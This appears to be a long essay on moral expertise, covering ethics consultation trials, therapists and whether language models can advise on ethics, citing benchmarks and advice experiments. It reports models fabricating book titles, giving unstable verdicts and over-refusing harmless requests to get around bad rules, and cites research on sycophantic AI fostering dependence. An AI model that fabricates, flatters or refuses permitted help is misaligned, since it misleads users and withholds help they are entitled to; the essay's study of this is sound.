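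But a decision can only be better by some standard. The man's wife and son might agree on every fact, consider every factor on Rasmussen's list and still disagree about whether to operate. Her account gives them factors to consider but no way to weigh them. The best reply is that many disputes rest on a misunderstanding, not on how people weigh the factors. When Childs hears that a patient is "in denial", he asks whether the patient has not understood the prognosis. Correcting such a misunderstanding improves the decision on almost any moral view. But this reply covers only some cases, and probably not the hardest ones.

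In the same year, Ana Iltis and Mark Sheehan set a higher standard, arguing that an ethics expert would have to know what ought to be done, or at least judge it better than other people. They held that anyone who claims this expertise must therefore explain what makes moral judgements true and how we find out which are true, or offer some other theory of what makes one person a better judge. They doubted that consultants could meet this standard and recommended against calling them ethics experts, although consultants may well be experts in other things.

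One could reply that people are often good at something without having a theory of it. A consultant who has advised two hundred families on such cases may judge them better than a surgeon who has advised three, even if neither can say what moral truth is. This seems plausible, but to test it we would need a record of the consultant's judgements and a way of assessing them. Without these, Iltis and Sheehan are right to be cautious about the title.

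Brummett and Salter, in *Taxonomizing Views of Clinical Ethics Expertise*, sort the positions by whether they hold that ethicists can give justified recommendations about actual patients. Whether ethicists can do this depends partly on what a recommendation is for. Watson and Guidry-Grimes contrast two views of how to treat what an expert says. Linda Zagzebski thinks it should replace one's own reasons, since people who defer to experts are right more often. Jennifer Lackey thinks it should count as one piece of evidence among others. She gives the example of hospital ethicists, whose job, in her view, includes explaining the problem clearly and answering questions as well as being right. Such an adviser can be useful without meeting Iltis and Sheehan's standard, because a surgeon can examine the adviser's reasons before acting on them.

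Matthew Butkus defends a different requirement, clinical experience, in his chapter of the same collection, *The Necessity of Clinical Experience in Medical Ethics Expertise*. Watson and Guidry-Grimes support this requirement by comparing hospital consultations with a seminar on abortion, where philosophers can stipulate the facts and discuss what makes something a person. A hospital consultant also has to consider whether the patient can decide, what her religion and the law allow, what her insurance covers and what might go wrong medically, all while some facts are missing and the decision cannot wait. They conclude that an adviser needs at least some clinical knowledge and some experience of real decisions.

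That is a good argument against sending someone straight from the seminar to the ward, but a weaker one for requiring a medical or nursing career. Childs says that the ethicists at Mercer join the doctors and nurses on their daily rounds of the intensive care unit. After a few years of this, a philosopher who had never treated anyone would have plenty of clinical experience, having heard hundreds of decisions discussed and seen the results of many of them. This is the sort of immersion that Collins and Evans ask for.

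### Trials in intensive care

The largest trial, by Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues (2003), took place in the adult intensive care units of seven American hospitals. AHRQ, the government agency that funded it, reports that the researchers compared 278 patients who were offered an ethics consultation with 273 who received the usual care. Every case involved a conflict over values, for example about whether to continue treatment. The consultants put the issues in plain ethical terms, drew on hospital policy and the law, and considered the patient's known wishes. They then helped people carry out what they had agreed on, or looked for ways to resolve their disagreements.

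About as many patients died in one group as in the other. The difference was in how long the dying patients spent in treatment. Nanavaty, in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, gives the averages for patients who died before leaving hospital:

| Average number of days | Ethics consultation | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 8.66 | 11.62 |
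| In intensive care | 6.42 | 7.86 |
| On a ventilator | 6.52 | 8.22 |
| On artificial nutrition or hydration | 7.36 | 8.38 (difference not statistically significant) |

AHRQ adds that 87% of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives found the consultations helpful. Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022) report in *Clinical ethics consultations* that the researchers interviewed 272 doctors and nurses and 109 people who spoke for a patient, but only two patients.

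Three fewer days in hospital is a benefit if the treatment was only prolonging the patient's death. But a consultant who steered every family towards stopping treatment would also shorten stays. Nanavaty reports that staff and relatives did not feel coerced, which is some evidence against such steering. Still, the trial measured how long treatment lasted, not whether stopping it was right in each case.

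A smaller trial came closer to measuring what consultants are trying to do. In *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014) studied 62 patients in three surgical intensive care units in Taiwan whose doctors or nurses had asked for a consultation, and randomly assigned 33 of them to the consultation group. The people involved agreed on the goal of care in 28 of those 33 cases, but in only 7 of the other 29. After the conflict arose, patients typically stayed in hospital for 7 days in the consultation group and 21 days in the other group.

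This is a large difference, but the researchers defined agreement differently in the two groups. They counted a consensus after a consultation if anyone followed one of the options the consultant had called acceptable, whereas without a consultation the family and the medical team had to agree on an option themselves. The staff also knew which patients had a consultation and may have tried harder with them. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than the reported difference.

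*Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, a Cochrane review with searches up to September 2018, found only four randomised trials, with a total of 1,165 patients. None directly measured the reviewers' main outcomes, such as distress among staff or patients' quality of life. One trial measured satisfaction with care. High satisfaction was reported by 75% of patients and their representatives with ethics consultation and 84% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

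The evidence on length of stay is stronger. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units* cites a pooled estimate that ethics consultation shortens intensive care by 1.21 days without affecting mortality, and rates this evidence as moderate to high in quality. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* pooled trials of many kinds of help for people who decide on a patient's behalf. Stays were about two days shorter among patients who died, but not clearly different among patients overall.

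It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from ethical skill. *Ethics consults the talking cure*, a 1998 commentary on an earlier study, describes the consultants as people who helped staff communicate, with "no ethicist ex machina who dropped in and told everyone what was right". At a hospital where Childs used to work, the ethicists required a family meeting for every patient who had been on a ventilator for 72 hours. He says that people reached an understanding in almost every case, even when the dilemma had seemed intractable, and that patients spent less time in intensive care. Perhaps anyone who brought the family and the doctors together would have achieved much of this. The Taiwanese trial gives some reason to think that consultants add more, because the usual care there could also include family meetings.

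Chen and colleagues mention four outcomes that researchers have proposed for judging consultations: whether the result was ethical, whether people were satisfied, whether staff learned anything, and whether the conflict ended. They add that nobody had reported an instrument for measuring whether the result was ethical. They also point out that a consultant may handle a case very well and still leave the family dissatisfied because it did not get what it wanted. So the trials show that consultants can help end some conflicts sooner, but we do not know how often they give the right advice.

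### Taking up another person's viewpoint

Audu, Hartsock and Wocial (2023) interviewed 48 clinicians who had been involved in an ethics consultation. According to the trade-press article, 42% took up the patient's perspective, 31% took up the clinicians', and 25% took up both. So about two thirds came to see the case at least partly as the patient did.

It is useful for an adviser to bring this about, and doing so depends heavily on being able to talk with both sides. A consultant must follow what the doctors say to know what they have failed to see, and must draw out the patient to have anything to tell them. But the clinicians were describing their own change of view, and there was no comparison group. Some may have sympathised with the patient from the beginning. Adopting someone's viewpoint is also not always an improvement. In the amputation case, a surgeon could adopt the wife's viewpoint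 and operate on a man who had meant his refusal.

### Consultants with and without clinical training

No study seems to have directly compared consultants who have treated patients with consultants who have not. The trials in the Cochrane review all compared consultation with usual care, and the reviewers could not compare one model of consultation with another. Bell and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and found that the consultants' credentials varied considerably and that many of the studies did not state them.

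Comparing results across trials reveals little about the effect of consultants' training. The consultants in Taiwan had all had more than ten years of clinical training. Bell and colleagues describe an American trial with 384 patients in which the ethicist had a master's degree, a doctorate, a fellowship and three years' experience as a hospital ethicist. But this ethicist approached patients who had been in intensive care for at least five days, before anybody had identified an ethical problem, whereas the consultants in Taiwan came when staff asked for them. Any difference in results could be due to that.

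In *The VALUE Study*, Masilla, Corsano and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 professionals at a hospital in Rome whose ethics consultants are doctors (mostly specialists in forensic medicine) and philosophers trained in bioethics. Of the five who said explicitly who should do the job, three wanted a doctor and two would accept someone else with enough clinical expertise. Eleven discussed consultants' basic training, and almost all wanted it to be grounded in healthcare practice, with ethics added. Three were open to philosophers because they valued their analytical way of thinking.

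The staff also valued having an outsider. One said that people immersed in a problem cannot see many aspects of it objectively. But a doctor from another department might also see the case more objectively, so this is not an argument for philosophers in particular.

These are preferences, mostly from doctors, and the interviewers did not check whether cases went better with one kind of consultant. The hospital would be a good place to test this, since it handled about 160 consultations in 2024 and 2025. It could randomly assign new cases to a doctor or a philosopher with similar consulting experience. Researchers could then compare what each noticed, and whether families and staff still supported the decision some months later.

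### How ethics professors behave and judge

Ethics professors are fluent in moral argument. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared them with other philosophers and with professors in other departments on everyday conduct such as voting, giving to charity, staying in touch with their mothers and answering students' emails. They relied partly on self-reports and partly on direct checks, such as voting records. On the whole, the ethicists behaved no better than the others. They were much more likely than professors outside philosophy to say that eating meat is wrong, but not clearly less likely to have eaten meat at their last evening meal.

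People can become very good at moral argument without behaving noticeably better. They may lack willpower, but this need not affect their advice, because acting well and judging well are different abilities. For example, an ethicist who eats beef may still be right that eating it is wrong.

A less comfortable explanation is that some ethicists may say eating meat is wrong because the arguments in their field lead to that conclusion, without ever having seriously considered giving it up. They would then be able to discuss a moral demand fluently without knowing how hard it is to meet. An adviser like this might tell the daughter that she must keep her promise to her father, and badly underestimate what another five years of broken sleep would do to her. Schwitzgebel and Rust's results do not show how common this is, or how the same people would have behaved if they had never studied ethics.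 The results also concern professors, who are not usually paid to advise anyone.

Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers' moral judgements depend on the order in which they consider cases. In one well-known pair of cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one case, the person can divert it onto a track where it will kill one, and in the other, the person can push a man into its path. Many people accept the diversion and condemn the push. But their verdict on one case can depend on whether they have just considered the other, although the facts are the same in either order. In 2012 and 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that philosophers, including specialists in ethics, were about as susceptible to this order effect as other people. The order also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. Asking people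 to think carefully before they answered did not remove the effect.

This is worse news for advisers than the research on conduct is. If the daughter's adviser has just spoken to a man who put his mother in a home so he could sell her house, the adviser may judge the daughter more harshly than he would have the day before. Training in argument apparently does not protect him from this, and it may help him find a principle to justify his reaction.

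Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study does not show that moral experience would protect an ethicist from being swayed by the previous case. They compared philosophers with people who had less philosophical training, not with people who had faced similar choices, and hardly anyone has faced a real trolley problem. A nurse who has seen many families decide about care homes might have steadier opinions on that subject, or might be just as easily swayed by her last case. Consultants have an advantage over people who answer a questionnaire alone, because they hear the story from several people and can ask a colleague who has not just come from the same case.

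### Therapists who have recovered from the same illness

Human Concern, a Dutch centre for eating disorders, treats personal experience as a qualification. It actively hires therapists who have recovered from an eating disorder and trains them to use what they learned from it. One therapist in Wehrens and Walters's imitation games did not know how a mirror can affect a patient's day, which a recovered therapist would probably have known.

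de Vos, Netten and Noordenbos (2016), in *Recovered eating disorder therapists using their experiential knowledge in therapy*, surveyed 205 of the centre's patients and about two dozen of its therapists. Nearly all the patients (97%) saw advantages in having a therapist who had recovered. By far the most common was that they felt recognised and heard, which 82% mentioned. Only 26% mentioned that the therapist knew more about eating disorders or had more insight into them. One patient wrote that she had always been very ashamed, but was not ashamed at the first meeting, because the therapist already knew what was going on.

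These patients, then, most valued being able to talk openly. That can improve advice indirectly, since a therapist can only respond to what a patient is willing to tell her. About half of the therapists also thought their history gave them better insight, for instance because they could spot patterns quickly. All of them said that what they had learned from experience differed from what they had learned from books, and some found the lessons from experience easier to use and remember.

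The therapists use this knowledge selectively. They begin treatment by telling the patient their own life story, and later bring up parts of it when they think it will help, perhaps to show how recovery works or to encourage someone who is stuck. Many avoid details of their symptoms, and several never mention what they weighed. They named self-knowledge and training as the main conditions for doing this well. All of them had also studied counselling or psychology, so their experience supplemented their professional training.

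The therapists were more worried about the drawbacks than their patients were. Only 11% of the patients saw any, but 81% of the therapists mentioned the danger of identifying with a patient or projecting their own history onto her. A therapist might assume that the patient's illness worked the same way as her own, or fail to challenge a habit that she had not quite overcome herself. Half of the therapists mentioned becoming too involved, for example by letting therapy go on too long.

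The survey cannot show that recovered therapists get better results. It had no comparison group, all the patients came from a centre that regards recovered therapists as one of its strengths, and two of the three researchers worked there. Most of the patients (68%) had been treated for their eating disorder before, so they could compare this treatment with an earlier one, but we do not know how they would have done with an equally good therapist who had never been ill.

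A few therapists reported that patients had felt misunderstood because the patients' disorders were much more severe than the therapists' own. The same could happen to an adviser who had moved her mother into a care home. If the mother had settled in within a week, a daughter whose frightened father had begged never to go might reasonably doubt that the adviser knew what moving him would be like.

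## Whether language models have interactional expertise in ethics

The ethicists and therapists in these studies had all grown up among other people, whether or not they had treated patients or been ill themselves. Language models learned to talk about promises and illness mainly from written text. If learning from text has not given them interactional expertise in ethics, there is little point in asking whether such expertise is enough for an AI adviser or judge.

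Collins doubts that language models have interactional expertise in ethics. He argues that they have no moral compass because they do not go through the stage of life in which people acquire one.

### How children and models learn

Collins starts with how a child learns to speak and picks up its first moral concepts at home, in what he calls primary socialisation. Reading and writing come later, at school, and specialist skills later still. A parent calls a rattle a rattle every time, and Collins speculates that this consistency teaches the child that the world is stable and that descriptions of it can be true. If the parent called the same object a rattle one day and a dog the next, the child might never learn to talk. So in learning a language a child also learns to tell the truth, which Collins considers the first step towards a moral sense.

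A family can teach this because it is small, its members trust one another, and it shields the child from most competing descriptions. Relatives and neighbours then confirm what the parents have taught. Some families have values very different from those of the society around them, but these values usually stay marginal because other people seldom reinforce them.

A model starts much later in this sequence, with text from the internet. People with eccentric views are often the most active online, and some attract large followings. In this text, the values that hold a society together therefore look much like those of its outliers. They may differ in how often they appear, but Collins sees no guarantee that the more common view online has more standing in society. Learning from such text works very well for grammar, since nearly everyone who writes English online is fluent, but much less well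 for content, because the writers contradict one another.

He does not think the problem is that models lack consciousness. He imagines a newborn baby who can miraculously read and who learns about the world only from the internet. The baby would be conscious but would not form a stable picture of the world either.

Developers correct their models afterwards, through human rankings and other methods. OpenAI, for example, sent tens of thousands of snippets of text to a firm in Kenya, whose workers labelled the toxic ones. Collins calls this "retrospective socialisation" and compares the programmers to surrogate parents who arrive late. Adults also correct children, but the children already have a sense of truth that the correction can build on. Collins thinks a model with a human-like moral compass would have to grow up in an ordinary family. To do so, it would need to follow speech and recognise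 objects, which he considers within reach of future technology.

His main evidence is that models make things up. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong date and a mistake in the title, one did not seem to exist, and two were other people's books with altered titles. He concluded that the model did not know the difference between true and false.

The weakest step in this argument is the one from naming things to honesty. Liars and honest people both need to know what is true, and a child who has learned the word "rattle" can use it to deny having broken one. Consistent naming may be necessary for honesty, but parents must teach honesty in some other way, perhaps by trusting the child less after a lie. A model could likewise learn which statements are true without tending to make only those.

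Small, trusting groups also pass on bad values. The children of slave owners learned at home, often from affectionate parents, that slavery was normal, and their neighbours agreed. Some of these children might have judged slavery better if they had heard a wider range of opinions. A language model's training text at least includes the arguments of people whose own neighbours ignored them.

Collins's argument is also about how models learn, whereas the judge in an imitation game does not consider how the players learned to talk. His account of childhood gives us reason to expect models to fail in certain ways, but we need tests to find out whether they do.

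### Conversations and feedback as a substitute for growing up

One could reply that models do get something like immersion. Their training text contains many conversations, including people asking strangers what to do about their parents, and human feedback then corrects the models. The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks models clearly acquire some deep moral understanding just by learning to predict text. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he asks why they learn good moral reasoning from text that contains so much bad reasoning. If models do learn it, this is a problem for Collins, who expected such a mixture to produce no stable view.

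The feedback is a poor imitation of ordinary correction, though. A newcomer who says something foolish to a group of carers can see how they react, ask what was wrong and try again the following week. Someone who ranks a model's answers is usually a stranger who picks the better of two texts, often without giving a reason, and moves on to the next pair.

Collins and Thorne accept that models may soon learn from speech as well as text, but they think this would be dangerous. Scientists control who takes part in the conversations that produce new science. If a model learned from everyone's speech, nobody would exercise that control, and developers could hardly correct so much material afterwards.

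Their concern about speech seems more serious for physics than for everyday morality. Physicists often decide in conversation what to take seriously, but people have written about broken promises for thousands of years, in letters, novels and now online forums. An anonymous forum may contain admissions that a carer would never make to a friend. So text probably supplies much of what a person would learn from ordinary moral conversation, but probably less of what the staff of a particular dementia ward say to one another, or what the members of an ethics committee say after the researchers have left the room.

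### A familiar puzzle after the apocalypse

In June 2026 Collins, Thorne, Paul Newbury and Evans published a list of 13 kinds of failure in language models. Three concern a model's inability to assess what it knows, four concern the way models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) explains two of the paper's terms. Children develop a "classroom sensibility", a sense of when evidence is sufficient and when they should admit they are unsure. Models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer even when they lack a good basis for it.

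An adviser with this tendency would tell the daughter what to do about her father when it should ask her something first. Collins and Thorne devised a test for a similar failure, in which a model gives the standard answer to a question that only looks standard. They based it on the Monty Hall problem, a well-known game-show puzzle. A car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. The contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant choose whether to switch to box B.

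The contestant should switch. Box A had a 1/3 chance of containing the car, and opening C does not change that, because the host can always find a goat to reveal. Box B therefore has a 2/3 chance. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, so the contestant could see the car, but it still recommended switching. Later versions took the glass into account. Collins and Thorne suspect that people had discussed Fraser's question online in the meantime, or that the developers had corrected the answer by hand.

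They therefore wrote a new version, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. In late April 2025 they gave it to 20 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. All 20 advised switching. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one.

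Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to a group of people and then asked them the same question. They received 14 replies and rejected two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the original solution. The other ten respondents all raised the possibility that a goat would be worth more than a car. Two of them were still confused about the odds. One wanted to switch to box C, where the goat was already visible.

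The difference is striking, but the comparison was not quite fair. The people had just heard the ordinary solution, so they had reason to suspect that the apocalypse was there for a purpose, whereas the models received only the question. One of the rejected replies was just "yes", and whoever gave it may have missed the point, as the models did. The models also date from early 2025, and newer ones may well take the goat into account.

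Collins and Thorne expected that models would soon get the question right, because their own paper would add the answer to the written record. Their explanation is therefore hard to refute with any one puzzle, since they can attribute a later success to copying. To test it, someone would have to write many new puzzles, keep them unpublished and see whether newer models did better on all of them.

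The test is not about morality either, but an adviser can make the same sort of mistake. The daughter's question resembles thousands of others about care homes, and the usual answer is that she must look after herself too. That answer would be wrong for her if what she really wanted was permission to keep her promise.

### Original thought in mathematics and in ethics

Collins and Thorne conclude more broadly from such failures that models match PhD students at searching the literature but not at original thought, and that models fail as soon as somebody asks a new kind of question.

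This no longer holds as a general claim. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's report that month, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Nobody had written the answer before, so the model could not have found it in the literature.

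Collins and Thorne allow an exception for what they call hypernormal science, such as molecular biology, in which researchers agree so completely on assumptions and methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics does not seem to fit this exception, though they might argue that it does because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. They say that hypernormal work is limited only by time and resources and does not need creativity, but mathematicians did not settle Erdős's conjecture in eighty years, so they evidently needed more than additional time.

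We can infer much less about ethics from this result. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and developers can train a model on problems where a program confirms the answer, but no program can confirm that the daughter should move her father. A model might therefore be highly original in mathematics and still repeat conventional opinions about care homes, or produce original opinions that are wrong. The disproof does show that learning from text does not prevent a model from producing new ideas, so we should not assume that models cannot have a new thought about a promise.

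Interactional expertise does not require making discoveries, and Collins made none in gravitational-wave physics. But he had to say something sensible when a conversation moved to something new, as when he asked Barish about power recycling. An adviser needs the same ability.

### Fluency in moral discussion

A model could produce sensible moral talk by repeating what people have said about similar cases. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, therefore proposed in *Nature* in 2026 that developers test for moral competence as well as moral performance. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of co-author Joshua May's university, a model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. May does not believe that current models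 are competent in this sense, though he thinks future ones might be.

Models' training data probably includes most published moral puzzles, along with people's comments on them. The *Nature* paper therefore recommends new questions whose expected answers a model cannot easily predict. One of its examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) showed how much the choice of cases can affect the result. They first gave 12 short cases from published research to six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3) and to 22 non-philosophers, and kept the best human answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, judging which better picked out the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a clear conclusion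 and identified missing information.

No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of these, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. Its score for picking out relevant features implies that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. Four models were also better at saying what else they would need to know. This is some evidence against the response imperative, but the researchers had asked for missing information, and a model that can list good questions on request may not ask them when somebody simply wants advice.

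In the second experiment in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the researchers used 12 unpublished cases, took out morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score implies that judges would prefer the human answer about 59% of the time, whereas they had slightly preferred Claude's in the first experiment. The published cases had made the task easier by leaving out everything irrelevant.

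Lazar, one of the researchers, has since come to a more favourable view. His lab built a set of 1,000 cases and added distractions, such as irrelevant details or the transcript of an unrelated chat. Capable models picked out much the same features with or without the distractions, but a very small model's choices were completely disrupted. Lazar says that finding what matters in a written case now seems basically solved, but that the test may be too easy. It compared each model's answers with its own earlier ones, so a model that missed the same important fact both times would have looked consistent.

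The most detailed test of moral reasoning is *MoReBench* (2025). Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote marking criteria for its 1,000 cases. In some cases a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system has to act. There are 23,018 criteria, with at least 20 for each case. The experts gave each criterion a weight from +3, for something a good answer must include, to −3, for something that would badly damage it. An AI judge, GPT-oss-120b, decided which criteria each model met. The table gives results for 14 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.

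| What the criteria check | Average share met | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the relevant considerations | 53% | 32% and 69% |
| Reasons clearly and gives support | 54% | 32% and 71% |
| Explains how the considerations weigh against one another | 48% | 27% and 65% |
| Helps the person find a way forward | 50% | 27% and 71% |
| Avoids illegal or harmful advice | 81% | 72% and 86% |

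The models were much better at avoiding harm than at weighing one consideration against another. That would be a serious weakness in an adviser, because the daughter already knows that her promise matters and that she is exhausted, and she needs help weighing the two. Models that did well on mathematics tests were no more likely to do well here.

But these scores are for the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, or a summary of that reasoning, not the answer itself. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 32% on helpfulness, partly because its notes included a plan to offer a balanced analysis but not the analysis itself. Someone who jotted down "be tactful about the promise" before talking to the daughter would also score badly.

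It is also hard to say what a good score is. *MoReBench* checked its criteria against careful analyses of 30 cases, written by experts and each about 500 words long. These averaged only 0.53 when the experts argued for one side and 0.55 when they argued for the other, where 1 is perfect. Lazar and a colleague instead asked models to write marking criteria, as the philosophers had done. By the benchmark's own scoring, the models' criteria matched the philosophers' by as much as 89%. Lazar concludes that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". But listing what a good answer should weigh is easier than weighing it, so the 89% does not fully offset the low scores for weighing.

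The evidence on fluency therefore favours the models. They can discuss a written moral problem at least as well as most people, and can probably list the relevant considerations about as well as a philosopher. By the standard that Collins applied to himself among physicists, this is a large part of interactional expertise. But this fluency covers only what somebody has put into words. Lazar points out that anyone who has reduced a real situation to a few hundred words has already done most of the work of noticing what matters. The daughter does this work when she types her question, and she may leave out that her father is calm in the mornings because she does not realise it matters.

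### Stability when a case is reworded

Haas and colleagues propose varying both the morally relevant and the morally irrelevant details of each test question. A person who understands why a promise matters should give the same advice if the typeface changes, but perhaps different advice if they learn that the father has forgotten the promise. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

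Models have often failed the easier half of this test. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not stand. In another study, which the *Nature* paper cites, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models showed stronger forms of biases that psychologists know from people.

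Lazar's lab tested whether models' values are consistent. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from less to more desirable. For example, a treatment might save 10 people in one version, 20 in the next, and so on. Models chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements 20 times, with the order reversed in half of the trials. A model with consistent values should choose a statement more often as it becomes more desirable. The best models followed this pattern 70 to 80% of the time. One base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, followed it only 10% of the time.

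This suggests that retrospective socialisation makes a model's preferences far more coherent and doesn't just cover up bad answers. But models were less coherent on subjects further from those that such training usually covers. Lazar suspects that on unfamiliar subjects they fall back on the base model's jumbled preferences, though his lab hasn't yet tested this. If he is right, Collins is right that late correction works less well on subjects the developers didn't think of.

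People's moral judgments are unstable too. Philosophers' verdicts on the trolley cases depended on the order in which they read the cases, so perfect consistency would be too high a standard for interactional expertise. But an unstable model can do more harm than an unstable philosopher, because everyone who phrases a question the same way gets the same slanted answer.

The results on distracting details suggest that newer models have become more consistent about which facts matter. They don't show that the models' verdicts are consistent, and most of the evidence on verdicts suggests otherwise, though it comes mainly from models of 2025 or earlier. A developer could test the consistency of a model's verdicts on the daughter's question in an afternoon by asking it in fifty wordings and then changing one fact that ought to matter.

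### Serious moral views and fringe ones

The physicists who ignored Clapham's paper did so largely on tacit grounds. Collins and Thorne doubt that a model could do this except by copying judgements that people have already written down. As a partial test, they asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model's answer was no. These models can evidently distinguish fringe from mainstream claims about vaccines, but the question has been in the news for decades and the mainstream answer is widely available online. Developers may also have overridden other answers. Collins and Thorne plan to repeat the question to see whether political pressure on American vaccine research changes the answers.

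Models can identify serious moral theories that appear in every textbook. They can evidently also follow several serious views, some better than others. In a separate part of *MoReBench*, models had to reason about 150 cases according to one of five theories. They averaged 66% for Kant's ethics, 65% for Bentham's utilitarianism, 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% for David Gauthier's theory, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people.

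Language models are less good at reflecting the range of views that people hold. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that the models reproduced human judgements only where people largely agreed. People probably disagree about the daughter's question, so a model might present one reasonable opinion as obvious and treat another serious view as fringe.

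Another test is whether a model can tell a rule that deserves respect from one that is absurd or unjust, as a sensible person can. Lazar and two colleagues gave models harmless requests for help in getting around bad rules, along with requests that a model would be right to refuse. GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Grok helped with many of both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better, but every model was too inclined to side with the rule. Lazar attributes this to how developers train models, not to a lack of ability. The effect on the user is the same either way, and one would expect this sort of error from a model that had learned obedience through correction late in training without gaining a feel for when people normally make exceptions.

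Being fringe is also a weaker reason to dismiss a view in ethics than in physics. Abolitionists were once a small minority, and their view would have had little support in a model's training text from that time, or in what a child heard growing up in a slave-owning family. An adviser needs to be able to tell unpopular views that have good arguments behind them from those that don't, and neither upbringing nor word statistics seems to guarantee that ability.

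The evidence that models can tell serious views from fringe ones is weaker than the evidence for the other two abilities. Models recognise views that writers have already sorted, but none of these tests shows that they can sort a new one. A fair test would use unpublished arguments about care for people with dementia, some conventional, some strange but sound, and some well written but worthless. Experienced ethicists, carers and models would each say which arguments deserved a reply and why. If the models, which have had no childhood, picked out the strange but sound arguments as often as the people did, Collins would have to explain how they could do so.

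## Experiments on moral advice from AI systems

Many people already ask chatbots what they ought to do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice. Young people seem especially likely to do so. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of American adults under 30 said they had asked one for relationship advice. We do not know how many of these questions were moral, though questions about relationships are often partly about what people owe each other.

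Tests of models' moral reasoning, such as *MoReBench*, do not include a person receiving advice. Other experiments have measured what people think of a model's moral advice, whether it changes their minds, and what happens to them after they receive it.

### Ratings of moral answers

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 286 American adults compare answers by GPT-4 with answers by students in an introductory philosophy course. Each answer explained in a few sentences why an act was or was not wrong. Some of the ten acts were serious, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs, while others only broke a convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. For each act, the researchers picked the best answer from 68 students but used the first one GPT-4 gave.

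The participants first said which answer in each pair they agreed with more, which author seemed more intelligent, and so on. They did not yet know that a computer had written half of the answers, and only seven guessed it. They favoured GPT-4 on seven of ten measures, including fairness, trustworthiness and virtue, and had no clear preference on compassion, emotion or bias. The margins were modest, and on average people sided with GPT-4 in about two more pairs than with the student and judged it the more virtuous author in about one more.

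The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They were right about 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Most mentioned word choice and length, and GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer. This would count as failing Collins's imitation game, but nobody had told GPT-4 to pass as a student, and writing more polished answers than a student is little evidence of poor understanding.

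The cases were easy, however. Hardly anyone needs advice on whether armed robbery is wrong, and the daughter's question is much harder.

Later studies compared models with stronger human advisers. In 2025 Dillion and colleagues compared a model's advice with that of a newspaper ethics columnist, and people rated the model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) describes two studies, with 210 participants altogether, in which experts compared models' advice on well-being with the replies Reddit users had voted best. The experts rated the models higher for effectiveness and warmth, and were more willing to ask them again. Columnists and Reddit users reply to a written account without talking to the person first, so these comparisons leave out much of what a good human adviser does.

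### Advice that changes people's minds

People can admire an answer without changing their own judgment. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether a chatbot's moral advice affects people's judgments. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several different wordings whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers were for the sacrifice and others were against it. They then gave people either the diverting or the pushing version of the trolley problem, together with one of ChatGPT's answers. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

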